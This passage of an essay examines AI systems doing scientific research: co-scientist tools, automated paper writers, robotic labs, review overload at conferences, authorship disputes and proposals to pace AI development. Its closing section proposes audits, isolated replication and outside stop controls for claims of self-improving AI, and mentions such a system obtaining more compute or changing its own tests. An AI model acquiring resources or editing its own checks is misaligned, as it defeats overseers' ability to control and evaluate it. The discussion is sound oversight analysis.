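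In one test, several existing drugs that the system had suggested for leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another, researchers at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found the answer after years of work but had not yet published it. Within two days the system ranked the same explanation first, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described the DNA taking viral tails. The system had usefully connected published findings, but comparing its two days with the researchers' several years is misleading, because they spent much of that time on experiments to establish that the explanation was true. Google chose these cases to demonstrate the system, so they don't show how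 often it succeeds.

"AI Scientist" systems attempt more of the steps in research. The best-known, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposes an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews the paper. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at a major AI conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers gave one a score high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. But Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger set, and workshops accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference.

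An outside evaluation of the first version was less favourable. Beel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, found that coding errors ruined five of the system's twelve experiments and that the system described well-known ideas as new. Current models write far better code, so coding errors are probably less of a problem now, but better coding would not by itself improve the system's judgement about which ideas are new.

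Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an objective from a user and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from the system's reports, and about 79 per cent were accurate. The figure was around 85 per cent for statements about data analysis but only 58 per cent for those that interpreted the findings. Newer models may do better on both, but it makes sense that interpretation is harder, because a second program can check an analysis by repeating it, while checking an interpretation takes judgement or a new experiment.

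### Robotic laboratories

Robots can take over physical work if the experiment is repetitive. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved around an ordinary laboratory, looking for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. An algorithm chose each new batch based on the earlier results. People had already chosen the question, the ingredients and the measure of success, which made the remaining decisions fairly simple.

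Language models can now plan such experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The model proposed recipes for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested more than 36,000 of them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 per cent. People set the goal and handled some of the materials.

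The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is the best-known disputed case. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. People chose the targets from computer predictions. Software proposed recipes based on earlier papers, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system tried another.

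Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted crystals, different metal atoms occupy separate, orderly positions, whereas in the known compounds they are mixed at random, and the automated analysis had not reliably distinguished the two structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

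The A-Lab showed that robots can carry out this kind of synthesis, but the claim of discovery depended on how well the results were checked. If the checking is weak, a faster laboratory produces mistaken claims faster. The table shows who did each step in the main cases.

| Case | Question | Approach | Carrying out | Check | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean checkers, run by people with AI | People |
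| OpenAI's 372 results | People | AI | AI | Lean for 42 per cent | People |
| GPT-6.2 proteins | People | AI | AI designs, laboratory production | Laboratory test | People |
| AI co-scientist | People | AI | People | People | People |
| Sakana's AI Scientist | AI, within a set field | AI | AI | AI, then human reviewers | AI during a run, then people |
| Liverpool robot | People | People and algorithm | Robot | Instrument | Algorithm |
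| A-Lab | People | AI | Robots | AI, disputed | AI during a run |

### Decades of progress in a few years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends they cite, running AI becomes about ten times more efficient each year and the computing power for running it grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers of a given quality could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, once AI does as much research as people do, it would do far more within a year or two.

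Ideas get harder to find, but this alone does not rule out much faster progress. In the Jones model, with both exponents at 0.6 and human research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, progress at ten times the normal pace would require a 46-fold increase in research effort, then growth of about 48 per cent a year to sustain it. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, they would provide the initial increase in about 14 months. If thinking counted for only a third of research effort and the number of experiments never rose, the initial increase in AI researchers would have to be 100,000-fold, which would still take only about three and a half years at the same growth rate.

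The calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. This is nearly true in mathematics, where the compression has arguably begun, since the most-discussed problems were solved faster in six months than in the previous three decades. Much of computer science is similar. In chemistry, a good simulation can replace some experiments, and robots can run many of the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to get more from each experiment and eventually to build and run more laboratories. Both are plausible, but the second depends on how quickly robots and factories can multiply.

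Some equipment takes many years to build. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about 14 years from approval to its first beam. Better designs and automated construction might shorten this a great deal, but further analysis of old data cannot replace measurements at higher energies.

Medicine has delays that better equipment would not remove. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, so instant design would have saved at most two days out of eleven months. Vaccines had often taken a decade, so institutions can also move much faster than usual. Governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the stages of testing, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to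 compare. Advance funding and overlapping stages could also speed up work on a drug to prevent dementia, but researchers would still have to wait to see which participants developed the disease.

AI could increase the number of new treatments without making each one arrive sooner. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs. Running more trials at once would produce still more. But if each round of trials takes five years, researchers can complete only two rounds in a decade, so they can apply what they learn from one round to the next only once, however many trials each round includes.

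Researchers can sometimes measure a quick outcome, such as the result of a blood test or scan, instead of a slow one. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did make heartbeats more regular, but a large trial later showed that two of them increased deaths. A machine that searched for drugs by their effect on heartbeats would have found more drugs like these, and only a slow trial that measured deaths could have exposed the error.

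## How autonomous research would change the organisation of science

A drug trial can take years however quickly machines design the drug, and institutions add further delays. Journals, universities and funders developed around the amount of research that people can produce. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, estimated that the number of scientific journals founded had grown from about ten by 1750 to about 10,000 by 1900. That is a doubling every 15 years, so research was growing exponentially long before machines did any of it. If scientists multiply at that rate and work for 45 years each, seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are working at any given time, including in 1800.

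Price argued that the growth of science had to level off in an S-curve. Science had already grown about 100,000-fold, and he joked that another hundredfold increase would require two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. The number of papers has not levelled off as early as he expected. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, put the long-run growth at about 4.1 per cent a year, a doubling every 17 years. But his argument still holds for human scientists, because their number is limited by the size of the population.

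Machines would remove this limit on writing papers, but the number of people who can read and judge them would stay much the same. Nearly everything that scientific institutions do depends on those people's time.

### When papers outrun reviewers

Suppose a conference receives 800 papers a year and has just enough reviewers for them. AI then makes papers so easy to produce that submissions double every year, while reviewing capacity grows by 5 per cent a year.

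| Year | Papers submitted | Reviewing capacity | Share that reviewers can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 840 | 53% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 882 | 28% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 926 | 14% |

After three years, the conference receives 6,400 papers, but its reviewers have time for only 926. If it kept every unread paper for later, the backlog would be about 8,550 papers, or more than nine years' work. Doubling the reviewers' speed would delay the shortage by about a year, and a tenfold increase would delay it by only three and a half years. The conference can keep up in the long run only if reviewing speeds up as quickly as writing does, or if fewer papers arrive.

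The first year of this example is close to what happened at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* puts submissions at about 800 in both 2025 and 2026. The STOC website lists 1,665 for 2027. Part of the rise may be a one-time effect, as authors submit results that AI suddenly put within reach, so one doubling is weak evidence that submissions will double again. Submissions also rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and went from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

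STOC's committee worried about volume, but also about authors who could not explain their own papers. AI lets people solve an important problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it. The committee adopted these rules as experiments:

- **A limit of five papers per author.** This is meant to leave reviewers enough time to discuss each one.
- **Named human authors and public papers.** Authors have to stand behind their work, and reviewers can show a public paper to an AI system without breaching confidentiality.
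- **A video of 20 to 30 minutes.** At least one author has to appear in it and explain the work.
- **AI for everyone.** According to the STOC call for papers, authors must disclose substantive use, and reviewers remain responsible for their judgements.

The five-paper limit probably does little to reduce total submissions, since few people would have sent more, but it stops anyone from sending fifty. The video is a better idea because it tests what the committee cares about. Watching all 1,665 videos would take at least 555 hours, so STOC's *Author Video Instructions* make watching them optional, but allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. An author could still rehearse a talk that AI had written, and reviewers cannot ask questions during a recording. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but it would take more work to arrange.

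CVPR, a large computer vision conference, links submissions to the supply of reviewers. Each author can submit up to 25 papers, and at most one of these can have no author who qualifies as a reviewer. This helps reviewing capacity grow with submissions, but reviewers need a record of accepted papers to qualify, so the rule favours established groups. The organisers of FOCS, STOC's sister conference, are reconsidering what such a meeting is for. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask which traditional goals, such as selecting the best papers and introducing young researchers to the field, should remain priorities.

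### What machine-checked proof leaves to people

Computer-checked proofs can relieve part of the bottleneck. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 hours on a mathematics paper, 15 of them looking for mistakes. If Lean did that part, the reviewer could handle four times as many papers, which would delay the shortage in the example by about two years.

This works only if authors supply a formal proof and the statement it proves means what the paper says it means. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns about the translation between a computer's version of a concept and the human one. Lean already had a vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but a paper that introduces new concepts has no vetted definitions of them to rely on.

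The other five hours are spent on judging whether the result matters and whether anyone can learn from it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, divides the work on an open problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and eventually working it into the standard theory that students learn. Formal checking speeds up verification. Tao expects "proof abundance", in which each stage produces more than the next can absorb. Journals, prizes and hiring rules are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

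AI may also get better at explaining proofs, but Tao thinks an explanation can be too smooth. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes a similar weakness in AI-generated formal proofs, which often can't be added to Lean's shared library because they ignore the conventions that make results reusable.

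Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This rule would have held back the Riemann proof, which nobody could fully explain when it appeared. It seems too strict for such an important result, since others can use a certified theorem while people work out why it is true. The rule makes more sense for the many minor results that nobody will ever try to understand.

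### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested against the way AI companies use the subject. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies treating such problems as a benchmark.

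The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. If a company rushes to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, problems are solved without that insight. The medallists also fear for students, who learn by working on suitable problems.

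More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists’ letter by 16 September, but several mathematicians disagreed with it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to calling understanding the primary goal and problem-solving only a tool. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He thinks having both kinds of mathematician has been good for the subject.

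Proofs and Prompts, a website for essays by mathematicians, published further objections. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replies that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for output, so they have little reason to object when machines are good at producing it. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but does not want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

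Doğan's objection is the most useful, because mathematicians can decide what their field rewards but have no control over OpenAI. Tao had made much the same point in August, when he called for less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on explaining, refereeing and organising what others have found. The medallists' worry about students applies whatever one thinks mathematics is for. Gowers himself recalls learning a good deal when he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11.

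### Who gets the credit

It is unclear who should sign a paper when a machine had the decisive idea. Alper and colleagues hold that only humans should receive credit and bear responsibility. They argue that someone has to answer for a paper's correctness and citations, and that automated systems obscure the human work behind a result without replacing it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it.

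Companies follow other authorship conventions. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The best argument for naming the machine is that a paper signed only by the person who typed a prompt would credit them with ideas they did not have. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom also hold, in *AI and Mathematical Research*, that authorship needs rethinking.

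The two sides are closer than they look, because a paper can credit a machine for its contribution and still name a person who is responsible for all of it. Conferences are moving this way. For FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaces a ban on AI-generated text with a duty to disclose it, but still does not allow AI systems as authors.

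Such rules depend on honest disclosure. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and lists his own uses of AI in the essay, such as finding precedents and recalling words. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, monitored disclosure by opening every new paper in two fields over five days in September, recording whether it had an AI statement, and setting out to contact some of the authors. By late November, according to Quanta, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI. The share that used it is probably higher, because some authors don't disclose their use for fear of criticism, and penalising disclosure would lead more of them to hide it.

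Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify that an argument is valid, but not who deserves credit for its ideas. In October, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It showed that the theory's pure quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests.

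AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to search the literature and cite the first source of an idea, even if a model may have rediscovered it independently or nobody can trace where it came from. This is the right standard, since mathematicians follow it themselves and a company that can prove the theorem has the resources to search the literature.

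Better citation would not preserve human credit for long. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians normally cite the work they use directly, not the earlier work it builds on. If an AI proof uses a human theorem, and a hundred later proofs cite only the AI proof, the human author gets one citation instead of a hundred.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that evaluators ignore everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit only for what remains, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. This would discourage people from padding papers with AI-generated work. But what remains shrinks as models improve, so a paper could lose most of its merit by this standard between submission and review.

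### Training and hiring

A long list of publications used to show that a candidate had ideas and could carry them out, but for recent work it is now much weaker evidence. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty under which hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

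The limit removes the reward for mass production, and it is hard to answer questions in person about work one doesn't understand. The main weakness is unfairness between generations. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 can show six years of earlier papers, whereas a student who started in 2026 can show only three papers in all. Committees could correct for this by giving less weight to older papers too, but people wrote those when the number of papers a researcher had published was still informative.

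Training is the harder problem, because supervisors often give beginners the small, solvable questions that AI answers most easily. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in education, because the purpose of homework is not to produce correct answers. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, summarises the advice of a group of symplectic geometers, who would let doctoral students use AI but have them decide which questions matter and verify every result themselves.

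Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills fade when machines help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before and 22 per cent after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. If research skills fade in the same way, institutions will lose the people they need to check the machines, and may not notice until the researchers who trained without AI retire.

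### Whether the range of questions narrows

When thousands of researchers use the same few AI systems, they may ask similar questions. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent smaller, and later papers that built on it engaged 22 per cent less with one another.

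A likely explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to established questions. But the researchers could not assign AI use at random, so scientists who adopt it may differ from others in many ways. Most of the papers also predate systems that can propose research themselves.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in research proposals. Experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel, on average, than those of human researchers, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. One researcher would gain a fresh idea from such a model, but if a whole field used it, researchers would keep getting the same ideas. Newer models may repeat themselves less.

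Cheap research could also widen the range of questions that get studied. A university department that can't spend three years' salary on an obscure question might spend a few hundred dollars on computing. The effect depends partly on who chooses the questions. Alper and colleagues fear that companies will favour questions because machines can handle them. To counter this, funders could reserve money for questions where data are scarce or automatic checks are impossible.

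Narrowing is harder to correct if nobody notices it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett (2024) describe how researchers who use AI could miss it, and could produce more while understanding less. Researchers may believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a tool that predicts it. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it has a standpoint that comes from its training data and designers.

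Messeri and Crockett draw on research about how people think, and did not measure how often scientists fall into these traps. Their warning also fits some fields better than others. Mathematicians know that nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof, so they have no illusion of understanding it. The risk is greater when a machine explains its results fluently, as a system that interprets biological data does, and the explanation is wrong in a way that no automatic check would catch.

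### Three ways to divide the work

How much institutions have to change depends on how much of the research people hand over.

| Function | AI as a tool | Delegated projects with human review | Research run by machines throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Researchers choose each question | People set the goal and AI plans the work | Machines choose within limits that the owner sets |
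| Checking | People check, with AI's help | People check the finished result | Machines check and people sample |
| Credit | Human authors | Human authors disclose AI's part | No human discoverer, but the owner answers for errors |
| Training | Newcomers practise on real problems | Newcomers learn to brief and review machines | Universities have to teach research separately |
| Publication | Papers for people | Papers with records of AI use and formal proofs | Databases for machines, with summaries for people |
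| Refusing projects | At any step | Before the start and at review | Through limits fixed in advance |

Using AI as a tool requires better disclosure and perhaps limits on submissions, but leaves most institutions as they are. Much AI-assisted mathematics is now closer to delegation, in which a person poses a problem and reviews the result. Human judgement matters most at these two points, but the arrangement works only if reviewers have enough time. If each reviewer can examine one project a day and machines finish ten, nine go unreviewed. The laboratory may still call this human review, but in practice machines would be running most of the research. An institution could reach that point without deciding to, so it should record how much time reviewers spend on each project.

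Fully autonomous research would make sense first where errors do little harm and automatic checks work well, such as in the search for faster algorithms. It would be a poor choice for experiments with pathogens, where an error may be irreversible and people might learn of the project only after it had finished.

### Who owns the computers and who can stop the work

Research on this scale needs a lot of computing power. Companies own most of the chips and all of the strongest unreleased models, which gives them influence over the research agenda. They also see the unpublished ideas that researchers type into their systems, which is why Alfes and colleagues want rules against exploiting this access.

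Alper and colleagues propose publicly funded computing and research laboratories that are independent of industry. Funding so far is small. Torres reports that the Simons Foundation, which funds basic research, has started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt, with Anthropic and OpenAI contributing money, tools and computing. The programme also supports workshops on standards for evaluating AI. This creates a conflict of interest, even if nobody abuses it, because the companies are helping to pay for the standards by which others will judge their products.

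Ownership also determines who can stop the work. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. The pause held, partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and public funders could insist on the rules. A company that runs autonomous research on its own chips doesn't need grants or journals. It can halt a project at once, but outsiders often wouldn't know the project existed. In biology, control over materials would still help, because a firm that sells synthetic DNA can refuse orders from people or machines.

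The main proposals for AI research itself concern its speed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) says that mathematicians can see, without relying on the companies, that the speed of development is very worrying.

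Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Governments could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Burtsev's formula suggests that such a wait would matter much more once development is fast. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a company's lead takes almost four development cycles to double. If a cycle lasts six months, adding 75 days lengthens the doubling time from 1.9 to 2.7 years. If automation has cut the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it from about four months to 13. The wait would also rule out sustained hyperbolic growth, because it sets a minimum time for each cycle.

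The calculation assumes that companies cannot do useful work on the next model during the wait. Companies could also avoid the rule by releasing many slightly stronger models instead of one much stronger one, so regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit, since large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But a wait applies mainly to companies with the strongest models, and it would delay them while their competitors could keep working.

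In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

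This argument is convincing for most of science, which depends on slow experiments and scarce reviewers. It is less convincing for research inside an AI company, where a better training method can go from idea to use without involving any journal, regulator or customer. Institutions could therefore slow the spread of benefits while doing little to slow AI development.

### What a claim of autonomous evolution should trigger

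Sooner or later a company will probably announce that its AI system evolves without people. Such a claim costs little to make and could attract investors, so nobody should accept it on the company's word. But if it were true, it would matter a great deal, so dismissing it would also be a mistake. A sensible response begins with cheap steps:

1. **Disclosure.** The company answers the checklist for autonomous evolution, including who chose the goal and who could end the run. AGMAI's recommendations for mathematics cover much of the rest. They include the name of the model, the prompts, the time and cost, and the number of comparable problems on which the system failed.
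2. **Audit.** Outsiders read the full logs and count human interventions, including restarts and discarded runs. A month without human input means little if staff started 50 runs and reported only the one that worked.
3. **Replication.** An independent team repeats the run several times from the same starting point and with the same budget. It also runs swap tests between earlier and later versions, on problems that the system has never encountered.

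The First Proof project, which Tao describes, keeps its tests fresh by using research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. Experts referee the answers. In the second round, seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution from the four AI systems tested. The project measures ability, not self-improvement, but an auditor could give such problems to successive versions of a system.

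Replicating a system that really improves itself could be dangerous, so the team should use isolated computers, a fixed budget and an operator outside the company who can end the run. The company should not let the system obtain more computing power or change its own tests until the audit is finished. If the claim is false, these limits do the company very little harm.

If these steps began only after an announcement, a company with a real case would have a reason to keep quiet. The duty to disclose should therefore depend on something measurable, such as the share of research decisions that no person makes or reviews. The reports that the GovAI paper proposes on automation inside companies could provide that figure.
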